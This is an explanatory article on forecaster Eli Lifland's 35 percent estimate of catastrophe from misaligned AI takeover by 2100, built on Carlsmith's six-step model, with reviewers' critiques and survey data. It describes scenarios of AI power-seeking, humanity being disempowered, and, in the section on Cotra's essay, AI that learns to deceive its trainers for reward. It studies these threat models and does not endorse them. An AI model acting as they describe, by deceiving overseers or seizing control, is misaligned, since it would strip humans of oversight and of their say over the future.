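# Eli Lifland's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe

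## Who Eli Lifland is and what his number measures

Eli Lifland is a forecaster who studies how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and how likely it is to end in disaster. He is a research lead at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*. People who discuss AI risk often quote him as putting the probability of catastrophe at about 35 percent. That number, from 2022, is his estimate of the chance that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will permanently take control from humanity by 2100. He reached it using a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which breaks the danger into six steps and puts a probability on each.

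### From forecasting tournaments to AI risk

Lifland came to the subject through competitive forecasting, in which people assign probabilities to questions about the near future and a website scores them once the answers are known. He started forecasting fairly actively on one such site, Metaculus, in 2020 because COVID forecasting interested him, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective*. He then started a forecasting team, Samotsvety, with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere. The team competed on a platform then called CSET-Foretell, later INFER and now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In its description of itself, Samotsvety quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that the team won there with a score about twice as good as the runner-up's.

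He also has some technical background in AI. In his last year as an undergraduate, he worked on adversarial robustness, the study of how well a model withstands inputs designed to fool it, and co-created TextAttack, a software framework for producing such inputs in text. He then worked at Ought, a research organisation, and on Elicit, an AI research assistant.

Lifland got into AI risk by reviewing other people's long reports. He still recommends this to beginners, as he says in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. He names three works he reviewed: Carlsmith's report, William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI could pull away from human ability. The 35 percent figure comes from his reviews of Carlsmith and MacAskill.

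Lifland is a co-founder of the AI Futures Project, where he now works mainly on forecasting AI capabilities and is one of the lead authors of the project's forecasting model. He also helped found Sage, the organisation behind the AI Village, and still advises it. According to the AI Futures Project, he ranks second on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard.

### A credence about a single event

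A credence is a person's subjective probability that a claim is true. Someone with a credence of 35 percent in an AI takeover is about as confident of it as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn that holds 35 red balls and 65 white ones. But the credence isn't calculated from known proportions, and nobody can repeat the event to check it.

Tournament forecasts are different because there are many of them. They are usually measured by the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The RAND Forecasting Initiative publishes Lifland's relative scores, which compare his error with that of other forecasters on the same question, so a negative score means his error was smaller. He got −0.13 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 and −0.19 on whether Nvidia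 would acquire the chip designer Arm. One or two results like these could be luck, but luck tends to average out over many questions. A long list of forecasts also makes it possible to check calibration, such as whether roughly 35 percent of the events to which a forecaster gave a 35 percent chance happened.

Whether a takeover happens by 2100 is a single outcome by which to judge Lifland's 35 percent estimate. If no takeover happens, the evidence would favour a rival who had said 5 percent by only about 1.5 to 1, because the rival gave that outcome a 95 percent chance and Lifland gave it 65 percent. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would make the difference look much larger, at 0.0025 for the rival and 0.12 for Lifland. If a takeover does happen, the evidence would favour Lifland by 7 to 1.

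A "catastrophe" is also harder to verify than an event such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because whether humanity has lost most of its potential is partly a judgement about value. Carlsmith concedes that he did not word his six steps precisely enough for a prediction market, and he asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Lifland's tournament record is therefore some evidence of good judgement in general, but it does not test this particular estimate. Anyone assessing the estimate has to look at the reasoning behind it.

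### Four events called "doom"

People often call a figure like Lifland's a "p(doom)", informal shorthand for someone's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, but they use the term for at least four different events.

One is misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals permanently take control from humanity. Many AI systems, competing and bargaining among themselves, could leave humans powerless without any one of them ruling the world. Carlsmith compares humans in that position to chimpanzees today, which are powerless even though no one person or institution governs the planet.

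Existential catastrophe from takeover is a narrower event than takeover itself, because it also depends on what is lost. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as something that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. A takeover would not qualify if the AI systems went on to build an excellent future. Some people expect this because they think all sufficiently intelligent minds will converge on the right goals. Carlsmith thinks that is a bad reason for optimism. Greater intelligence will not make a program built to lose at chess aim to win instead. He grants that there are other reasons for optimism, for instance that the AI systems might be conscious and live well, so he leaves some room for a takeover that is not a catastrophe.

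Existential catastrophe from AI by any route is an even broader category. It includes disasters in which no AI system seizes power, such as one in which AI gives lasting power to the wrong people. Carlsmith explicitly excludes these from his estimate. Lifland raised this distinction on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as elifland, when he asked another writer whether a comparison of risks included AI-enabled coups and concentration of power.

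Lifland's figure is easiest to misread as the probability of human extinction, which is what many listeners take "doom" to mean. Asked on AXRP whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone, he put the chance at less than 50 percent. His main reason is that an AI in full control could keep people alive, for example by moving them to Antarctica, and lose only a little industrial growth. Even a very slight concern for humans might then be enough for it to spare them. He also mentions a more exotic motive, that the AI might spare humans as its side of an implicit bargain with distant aliens who care about them. Combining this 2026 remark with his 2022 estimate would put the probability of extinction through takeover, very roughly, below 18 percent.

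Two cases help distinguish the four. In one, an AI takes permanent control but keeps humans alive. In the other, a small group of people uses AI that obeys them perfectly to seize power permanently.

| Event | AI takes control, humans live on | Human group seizes power with obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | Yes | No |
| Existential catastrophe from takeover | Yes, if most of the future's value is lost | No |
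| Existential catastrophe from AI by any route | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the group's rule shuts out most good futures |
| Extinction | No | No |

The surviving humans in the AI's world might even be comfortable. If their situation is a catastrophe, it is because they no longer have any say in what becomes of civilisation. The human coup could be just as permanent and just as bad, but a probability of misaligned takeover excludes it because the AI did exactly what its operators wanted. Lifland does not regard such an outcome as safe. He remarked on AXRP that even the better of the two endings of *AI 2027*, in which the leading AI turns out to be aligned, may leave a large concentration of power.

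Lifland's own 35 percent is, strictly, the probability of existential catastrophe from AI takeover, because the last of the six probabilities he multiplied is the chance that a takeover would be catastrophic. He usually calls it the probability of takeover. For him the two are close, since he thinks nearly every misaligned takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Both differ much more from the probability of extinction, and from the probability of AI catastrophe of any kind.

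### Dates and conditions

Even when the event is fixed, the same beliefs can produce several numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour of all kinds, by 2070, and an 80 percent chance by 2100. She also gives a 40 percent chance that AGI, whenever it arrives, leads to takeover soon afterwards. Her probability of takeover is then 20 percent by 2070, 32 percent by 2100, and 40 percent if anyone builds AGI at all. A newspaper could report any of the three as her p(doom), and a reader who saw different ones in different years might think she had changed her mind.

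"Barring other catastrophes" is a similar condition. The forecaster sets aside futures in which, for example, a nuclear war ends AI development before the dangerous systems arrive. If our forecaster's 32 percent assumes no such interruption, and she thinks the chance of one is 10 percent, her unconditional probability of takeover by 2100 is about 29 percent. Lifland's 35 percent covers the period to 2100 and includes this condition.

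Differences of this kind can be large. The same eleven members of Samotsvety collectively gave 25 percent to misaligned takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, and 38 percent to existential catastrophe from AI, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The two estimates are consistent because the second assumes AGI's arrival and covers every route to catastrophe, as Lifland points out in a footnote.

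### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and made it public in April 2021. It concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems, abbreviated below as APS-AI. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, like scientific research, engineering or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and models the world accurately enough to represent what gaining power over humans would allow it to do.

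The table lists the six steps in plain words, with Carlsmith's 2021 probability for each. The last column shows the product of the probabilities up to and including that step.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS-AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
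| Alignment difficulty: safe APS-AI is much harder to build than APS-AI that would seek power but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

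Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Carlsmith's 65 percent for high-impact failures, in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, assumes that APS-AI is feasible, that the incentives to use it are strong, and that safe versions are much harder to make than dangerous ones that look good enough. His forecast that those conditions hold and the damage follows is the product of the probabilities up to that step, about 14 percent. Multiplying them is legitimate only because they are conditional. The chance that steps A, B and C all hold, for example, is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

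The two 40 percent steps lower the total the most. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expects a fully safe system to be very hard to build, but he doubts that dangerous ones will keep looking attractive. Ordinary testing should expose many of them unless they actively and successfully deceive their makers, and companies would have reasons to hold back systems they could not vouch for. On disempowerment, he argues that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control, and that the world might organize an effective response after a shock of that size. He adds that things would look dire by then.

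He gives shorter reasons for the remaining steps. He slightly doubts the incentives to build planning agents, because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work that seems to require one. He thinks smaller accidents might give enough warning to prevent high-impact failures, but he is pessimistic about international coordination and expects the less careful developers to go ahead and put pressure on the rest. He admits he has not thought very much about his 95 percent estimate for the final step.

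Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent by 2070. Carlsmith regards that as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe and would add a percentage point or two, since AI could also seize power by a path that skips one of the steps. The 5 percent also reflects doubt that APS-AI will be feasible by 2070. Assuming that it will be, which means dividing by the 65 percent given to that first step, raises the estimate to about 8 percent.

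He was never firmly committed to the 5 percent estimate. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had most in mind, and using his most pessimistic value for every step gave about 40 percent. In the discussion under his forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he told a critic who found 5 percent far too low that more than 10 percent was within his range, especially without the 2070 cut-off. A note added to the report in May 2022 puts his probability at more than 10 percent even with the 2070 cut-off. The note revises only the total, so the six figures in the table are still those from 2021.

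## How six estimates multiply to 35 percent

Lifland published two sets of probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps in September 2022. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book posted on 1 September, he estimated the risk up to 2100 at 35 percent. In a separate review of the Carlsmith report, he kept Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 and got 30 percent.

| Step, given the steps above | By 2100 (review of MacAskill's book) | By 2070 (review of Carlsmith's report) |
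|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 80% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Any AI-mediated existential catastrophe | No figure | about 35–40% |

The 2100 column assumes that no other catastrophe comes first. The two products imply that about six-sevenths of the risk through 2100 falls before 2070.

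The "~35-40%" in the last row is easy to confuse with Lifland's famous 35 percent by 2100, but it is for a different event and an earlier deadline. It does not require the catastrophe to pass through all six steps. It would cover a case he thought Carlsmith had left out, in which people deploy a dangerous system that does not look attractive to use. Read literally, it also covers disasters in which people misuse AI that obeys them.

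Only the first two steps differ between the columns. The timelines figure is lower for 2070 because there is less time. The incentives figure is five points lower for 2100, which is odd for the longer period. The two incentives figures are consistent if strong incentives would be no more than about 63 percent likely in worlds where APS-AI first becomes feasible between 2070 and 2100. More probably, the difference is just noise in a rough judgement. With 90 percent in both columns, the total for 2100 would be 37 percent.

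Lifland posted the second review on 30 September 2022, according to the list of posts under his username, elifland, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Carlsmith added the review on 14 October to his collection of reviewers' comments, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Lifland must have drafted at least part of the review before posting it, because it already contained an exchange with Carlsmith. The posting dates therefore don't show which set of numbers he settled on first.

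The 2100 version is the one others have used. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on *Forecasting* uses it as the worked example of how to break a question into parts.

### The missing 0.8

For its first five days, Lifland's review of MacAskill's book gave the probability as 40 percent. On 6 September, a reader commented that the six numbers multiply to 35 percent. Lifland replied that he had left out one of the two 0.8s. Without it, the product is 44 percent.

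The 44 percent was Lifland's independent impression, meaning what he believed from the arguments alone. He lowered it to the published 40 percent for his all-things-considered belief, which takes account of what other people think. After the correction, he gave 35 percent for both and recorded the change in a footnote. If he had lowered the new figure in the same proportion as before, his all-things-considered belief would have been about 32 percent.

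The 40 percent figure in this review came from a multiplication error. He remarked that the error changed very little about the post's main point, which is fair, since MacAskill's own estimate was far below both 40 percent and the corrected figure.

### Timelines and incentives

Lifland's 80 percent for timelines is really his probability of transformative AI (TAI), AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He didn't think the figure for APS-AI would be much different.

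He started from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, which forecasts TAI from the amount of computation it might take. One of its estimates assumes that developers would in effect have to rerun natural selection, using as much computation as every animal in evolutionary history. Even so, Cotra found a 50 percent chance of TAI by 2100, and Lifland took this as a soft lower bound. He went higher partly because AI was already speeding up AI research a little. Nvidia was using it to design chips, and language models were making Google's programmers slightly more productive. He also noted that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance at about 67 percent, and he thought Karnofsky expected TAI later than most of the people closest to being experts did. He said that more thought could move his estimate to anywhere between 60 and 90 percent.

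Several of Carlsmith's reviewers were much more doubtful. The philosopher David Wallace gave 10 percent by 2070, Leopold Aschenbrenner 25 percent and Ben Garfinkel 30 percent. Changing only this number in Lifland's 2070 calculation to Wallace's would cut the total from 30 percent to under 5. The evolutionary estimate doesn't fully answer such doubts, because it is a lower bound only if computation is the main thing missing, and Lifland put limited weight on Cotra's report as a whole.

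On incentives, Lifland argued that more general and agent-like systems had tended to be more useful so far, and he saw only reasons for that trend to strengthen. Carlsmith worried that collections of specialised programs might do most of the work instead. Another of Carlsmith's reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad, put the probability for this step at just 20 percent and wanted more clarity about what counts as agentic planning and how much strategic awareness a system needs. His complaint is reasonable, since a company could badly want an AI that plans research without wanting one that understands how to gain power over people.

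Lifland preferred an answer from Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer who later wrote *AI 2027* with him. Kokotajlo compared the question to asking in 1960 whether computers would be useful to armies. It was hard to predict whether battleships would beat aircraft carriers, but obvious that computers would have at least a few important military uses. Using Carlsmith's 80 percent for this step instead of 90 would lower Lifland's 2070 figure only from 30 to 27 percent.

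### Alignment difficulty

Lifland gave 75 percent to the claim that safe APS-AI is much harder to build than dangerous APS-AI that looks good enough to use, compared with Carlsmith's 40 percent. His basic reason was that controlling an agent much more capable than oneself seems very hard. He liked the analogy of a child who has to hire an adult to run a company and can't easily tell an honest candidate from one who only says the right things. He also saw little reason for hope in the progress of existing technical methods.

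Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems. Lifland found a counterargument in the review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that is pessimistic about alignment. Soares argued that a system may not need to look very good to be used, because the people deciding will be under pressure to convince themselves that things are fine. He expected the world to handle AI about as competently as it handled COVID.

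Wallace raised a different problem for Lifland's number. He suspected that learning how AI systems come to have goals is closely tied to learning how to build APS-AI. If so, developers who can build such a system will already know a good deal about directing it. Garfinkel thought selecting for systems that do not seek power might prove easy in practice, and gave 15 percent. Lifland had read Garfinkel's review and was mostly unpersuaded, though he accepted some chance that alignment would turn out not to be that hard. Perhaps developers could tell a system to do good things and not bad ones, train it fairly intensively against attempts to make it misbehave, and find that this mostly works. He put the chance of this below 50 percent.

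Thorstad's figure for this step was the lowest, at 0.1 percent. In later work, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he raises five challenges to the leading mathematical results meant to show that artificial agents are likely to seek power. These challenges weaken one argument for expecting power-seeking, but Lifland bases his 75 percent on the difficulty of supervising something more capable than the supervisor, not on those theorems.

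Lifland's biggest hope was that AI systems weaker than APS-AI could help automate alignment research and work out how to align the stronger ones. He had discussed the idea in a post on 23 August 2022, nine days before the review, but he wasn't sure how much it would help. If it lowered his 75 percent estimate to Carlsmith's 40 percent, the risk by 2100 would fall from 35 percent to 19 percent.

Carlsmith later discussed the same idea at length in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, possibly in very little time, and that human researchers are too slow and too few. He thinks the effort could plausibly fail in several ways, but that people can do a lot to improve the odds.

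Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that the plan could go wrong even if the automated researchers don't intend to sabotage it. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, and people who believed it could deploy a misaligned system. This objection is awkward for Lifland's hope because somebody still has to judge the work, just as the child has to judge the adult it hires.

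### From costly failures to loss of control

Lifland put the probability of high-impact failures at 90 percent. Once people are deploying misaligned APS-AI, he wrote, "I think we're in a pretty scary place." He reasoned that the failures would be correlated. If alignment is hard enough for one developer to get it wrong, others will probably get it wrong too, so more misaligned systems would soon follow a first one that did not take over. Even if everyone were careful at first, the systems would become smarter and more numerous. In his review of the Carlsmith report, he wrote that readers tend to ask whether a particular system will cause a disaster, when safety requires that no developer deploys one that does.

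The clearest dissent came from an anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, who gave 10 percent. This reviewer gave 80 percent to alignment difficulty, slightly more than Lifland did, but was optimistic that smaller accidents would serve as warnings and that developers would correct course.

Lifland gave disempowerment a probability of 80 percent, twice Carlsmith's figure. He argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power can already overcome a good deal of human resistance, and that with somewhat more ability it could disempower humanity. Only a narrow range of ability would let a misaligned system do that much damage without also being able to disempower humanity. Soares had made nearly the same point, and Lifland listed it among those that resonated with him most. Lifland allowed that a huge warning shot might alert people to the danger,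 or that killing everyone might be "really really hard".

The strength of this argument depends on how fast AI improves. If ability jumps over the narrow range, there is no warning. If it grows gradually, systems must pass through the range, and it matters how long that takes and what people do in the meantime. Aschenbrenner, who gave 20 percent, thought people could correct matters fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. People would control computing hardware and have better cybersecurity and help from other AI systems.

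A commenter on Lifland's review of MacAskill, posting as titotal, objected to this step in particular. titotal expected it to be very hard to build an AI with no damaging misalignment, but very easy to build one that does not threaten humanity's existence. Someone with that view might give high probabilities to the first four steps and a tiny one to disempowerment.

Lifland replied with a reference class, a set of similar past cases that can supply a starting probability. He asked how often more intelligent entities disempower less intelligent ones, past a certain level of intelligence, which gives a high starting probability. titotal answered that one could equally ask whether the side that begins a war with vastly more weapons, people and resources usually wins, or whether test subjects usually overpower their captors. Also, the less intelligent side has never before been able to write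 the other's brain. Lifland agreed that the choice of reference class matters a lot and is not obvious. It is hard to see how history could settle that choice, so the 80 percent depends mostly on the argument about the narrow range.

### Whether takeover would be a catastrophe

Lifland kept Carlsmith's 95 percent for the last step. He argued that an AI could have any of very many sets of values, and that a world optimised for most of them would be nearly worthless by human standards.

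MacAskill wrote in his book that AI agents would continue civilisation after a takeover, and that it is an open question how good that civilisation would be. Lifland thought it was at least 95 percent likely that the civilisation would be bad if the AI was misaligned. Aschenbrenner sided more with MacAskill and put the probability at only 50 percent. He thought the AI's values would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than human ones. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who put it at 80 percent, raised the possibility that humans had wrongly refused to give the AI systems power.

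With Aschenbrenner's 50 percent in place of 95, Lifland's figure for 2100 would be 18 percent, although humans would lose control just as often.

### Where Lifland and Carlsmith disagree

Lifland and Carlsmith both gave numbers for 2070, so their estimates can be compared step by step. Dividing Lifland's probability by Carlsmith's at each step shows how much that step contributes to the gap between their final estimates.

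| Step, by 2070 | Lifland | Carlsmith (2021) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 1 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.125 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% | 1.875 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 65% | 1.38 |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Product | 30.0% | 5.1% | 5.8 |

The ratios multiply to about 5.8. Because their logarithms add, they give a fair way to divide up the gap. By that measure, disempowerment accounts for 39 percent of it, alignment difficulty for 36 percent, high-impact failures for 18 percent and incentives for 7 percent. If Lifland had used Carlsmith's numbers for disempowerment and alignment difficulty and kept his own for the rest, his estimate would have been 8 percent instead of 30 percent.

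Lifland and Carlsmith disagreed about what happens between APS-AI becoming feasible and a takeover, not about when it would become feasible or how bad a takeover would be. If APS-AI is feasible and people have strong reasons to build it, Lifland's numbers imply a 54 percent chance that it disempowers humanity (0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80), and Carlsmith's imply about 10 percent. Carlsmith defended that 10 percent in the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, saying he did not see it as obviously overconfident, though he took some objections of this kind seriously.

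The ratio of 5.8 overstates how far apart the two estimates were when Lifland posted his review. Carlsmith had already raised his total to more than 10 percent in May 2022, which makes the gap less than threefold.

### What else Lifland drew on

Besides the Carlsmith report, Lifland named several influences, including Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. In Cotra's story, developers use human feedback to train an AI on many kinds of tasks. The AI learns that deceiving people sometimes earns a higher reward than honesty, and it takes over once many copies are in use. Lifland found the story fairly compelling, though he didn't expect events to follow it exactly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect disaster. Lifland thought most of the difficulties on the list were real, but he was more optimistic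 than Yudkowsky.

The estimates of his fellow forecasters in Samotsvety also influenced him somewhat. He had expected them to be very sceptical of Carlsmith's argument, but almost all gave disempowerment by 2070 a probability of at least 5 percent, and many gave it 10 percent or more. He and his colleagues had chosen members mainly for good scores and reasonable comments, so their estimates are a little more informative than a poll of people already worried about AI. He warned against giving these estimates too much weight compared with the views of people who had studied the subject for years.

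Lifland found the reviews by Soares and Kokotajlo the most compelling of those written on the Carlsmith report. They were also the two most pessimistic, with Soares estimating more than 77 percent by 2070 and Kokotajlo 65 percent. Kokotajlo may have influenced Lifland's individual numbers. In Carlsmith's published summary of the reviewers' answers, Kokotajlo gives 90 percent for incentives, 75 for alignment difficulty and 90 for high-impact failures, the same figures Lifland uses in his 2070 calculation. Lifland's figures for timelines and catastrophe match Carlsmith's. Only his 80 percent for disempowerment differs from both, falling between Carlsmith's 40 and Kokotajlo's 95.

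Lifland agreed with Kokotajlo on three steps, but he had read all the reviews then available before he published either calculation. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for those numbers than if they had reached them separately. Lifland did have his own reasons for each step, and people who give round numbers will sometimes agree by chance.

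## How far the number can be trusted

Lifland thought the method behind his 35 percent tends to underestimate the risk. In his review of the Carlsmith report, he complained that the six steps focus attention on how a catastrophe might happen. He wanted people to ask how humanity could reach a position where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

### Win conditions

He compared the problem to a strategy board game. Good players think about win conditions, which are midgame positions that will probably lead to a win, such as holding a strong set of cards. For AI, the final goal is a world with aligned APS-AI and almost no chance that anyone will create a misaligned system that ruins it. A win condition might combine an agreement among the main developers to slow down, weaker aligned AI that watches for dangerous systems, and a lot of alignment research.

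His objection has four premises:

1. Lasting safety requires a state in which no developer will deploy APS-AI that disempowers humanity.
2. The six steps lead people to think about particular systems instead, which makes it hard to allow properly for the number of developers.
3. If the safe state is hard to reach, some of the steps deserve very high probabilities.
4. People hesitate to give very high probabilities because it feels overconfident.

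If all four are true, people will put in numbers that are too low, and the product will be too low as well. Lifland's complaint was about people's intuitions. He accepted that the framing should make no difference in principle, since the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it must add up to 100 percent.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose each of ten developers has a 90 percent chance of never deploying a dangerous system. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten stay safe is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If they all succeed or all fail together, it is still 90 percent. Lifland expected developers' failures to be correlated, so the number of developers should matter less than it would if they were independent.

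Carlsmith replied that the probability of reaching a near-ideal future is too broad a question, because he would have to estimate the chance that people misuse aligned AI, that the future is merely mediocre, or that something other than AI destroys civilisation. But he agreed that it is important to reach a state in which nobody deploys disempowering systems, and that his report could have made this clearer. Lifland conceded that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope. He still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not they were close to ideal.

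Carlsmith's reply leaves that narrower question open, but nobody in the exchange quantified it. It is a weaker objection to Lifland's estimate than to Carlsmith's, because Lifland was already considering the number of developers when he gave high-impact failures a 90 percent probability.

### Chains of steps

Soares had raised a related objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He worried about the "multi-stage fallacy", in which splitting a claim into many steps makes it look unlikely. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain might give each step about 50 percent. Multiplying the steps together then gives about 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six, whatever the subject.

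Soares thought the later probabilities in a chain should usually be very high, because if the first two steps someone wrote down in advance come true, the reasoning behind the whole chain was probably sound. He found signs of the fallacy in his own numbers. His estimates for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument multiplied to 77 percent, but his quick estimates for the six-step version gave only 69 percent.

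As a check, he suggested also writing a chain of conditions for survival. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. He assigned these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, only as an illustration, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Moderate probabilities like those in a chain for disaster therefore make disaster look likely when they are applied to survival instead.

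Carlsmith answered that some claims really do require several things to happen, and that multiplying is the right way to estimate their probability, as with winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. He also pointed out that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, for instance if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. The chance of survival would then be higher than the product of the three conditions' probabilities.

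Lifland said his own view was somewhere between theirs. He found the six steps very useful but wanted to compare them with other ways of dividing up the problem. He was replying to titotal, who found it suspicious that all six of Lifland's estimates fell between 75 and 95 percent when the questions were so different. Lifland agreed that this was a little suspicious, but he did not find the high probabilities very surprising, because Carlsmith had started with a danger he already took seriously and split it into steps that must all happen.

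titotal replied that errors could just as easily push the total up. If some shared bias had doubled all six probabilities, the product would be 64 times too high, and Lifland's 35 percent should be about half a percent. Lifland accepted that correlated errors could work in either direction.

titotal also thought that reasonable answers to such speculative questions could run from one in a billion to near certainty. Lifland answered that past long-range predictions by futurists had, by his reading, come true about 30 to 50 percent of the time. That record is weak support for his number, because futurists choose which predictions to make, and titotal didn't accept that predicting smartphones was much like predicting the outcome of a war with AI.

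### How firmly he held 35 percent

In his review of MacAskill's book, Lifland called the 35 percent his independent impression. He noted that many people he respected gave lower numbers and some, including Kokotajlo and Soares, gave much higher ones. He decided to stay at 35 percent "for now", but thought he could end up anywhere from 10 to 90 percent after more thought and discussion.

Small changes to the six estimates can move the result across much of that range. Subtracting ten percentage points from each lowers the result from 35 to 16 percent. Adding ten points to each, with a cap of 100 percent, raises it to 65 percent.

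Someone who expects to become more worried on average should be more worried now, so a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later. If Lifland could only end up at 10 or 90 percent, his 35 percent would imply about a 69 percent chance of ending up at 10, so the range does not mean that he thought the two were equally likely.

He was more confident, at 90 percent, that MacAskill's 3 percent was too low. He meant that a hundred or so very reasonable people, including experts and forecasters with excellent records, would settle on a higher number if the world stopped for perhaps a thousand years while they deliberated about the evidence available today.

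A commenter, WilliamKiely, suspected that such a group would end up much closer to 0 or 100 percent than Lifland was. If so, Lifland's 35 percent might mostly reflect gaps in his own knowledge. Lifland expected less movement because he thought much of the uncertainty about something so complex was effectively irreducible. That is hard to reconcile with his own 10 to 90 percent range, which implies that ordinary reflection and discussion could move his estimate a very long way.

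### The other Samotsvety forecasters

Lifland surveyed his forecasting group, Samotsvety, in September 2022, and the group published the results about a week after his review. Eleven forecasters took part. Because the group leaned towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, he calculated separate results for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety.

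| Event | All 11 | The 5 | Range of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| TAI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Any existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The five gave TAI a slightly higher probability than the whole group did, but gave takeover a much lower one. Dividing the takeover figure by the TAI figure gives a rough probability of takeover once TAI exists. It is 31 percent for the whole group, 16 percent for the five and 44 percent for Lifland. Their disagreement is therefore about what would happen after TAI arrives.

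Lifland combined the forecasts by removing the highest and the lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds for the rest. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Forecasts of 5, 25 and 60 percent correspond to odds of 0.053, 0.333 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0263 and its cube root is 0.297, which converts back to a probability of 0.297/1.297, or about 23 percent. The ordinary average would be 30 percent. Working with odds gives more weight to differences near 0 and 100 percent, so moving from 1 to 2 percent counts as a large change.

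If he trimmed the smaller group in the same way, its 14 percent rests on only three forecasts. The eleven forecasts weren't independent either, because most of the forecasters had at least read the Carlsmith report and the group had discussed it section by section at weekly meetings. One of the eleven was presumably Lifland's own, since he thanked ten other people for theirs.

Lifland added Samotsvety's 25 percent to his review and left his own number at 35. In deciding whom to defer to, he ranked the group's combined forecasts below those of individuals such as Cotra and Carlsmith. He ranked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, below Samotsvety, though he admitted he was biased. He gave little weight to general surveys of AI experts because he thought most of them had not considered the question carefully.

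Sempere, one of the ten, later set out his doubts about high estimates of the risk in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023). He thought that long-run dangers might first appear in limited, less harmful forms, and that AI could count as AGI without changing the world very much. Either possibility would make a takeover less likely to follow from the arrival of advanced AI.

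### Estimates from outside the group

Most of the estimates from other groups that look comparable concern different events. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar and the institute later wrote up the results on AI. The forecasting company Good Judgment separately had superforecasters review the Carlsmith report. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees.

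| Who, and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI takeover by 2100, barring other catastrophes | 35% |
| Twelve reviewers of the Carlsmith report, including Lifland | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 0.00002% to over 77% |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover this century | about 3% |
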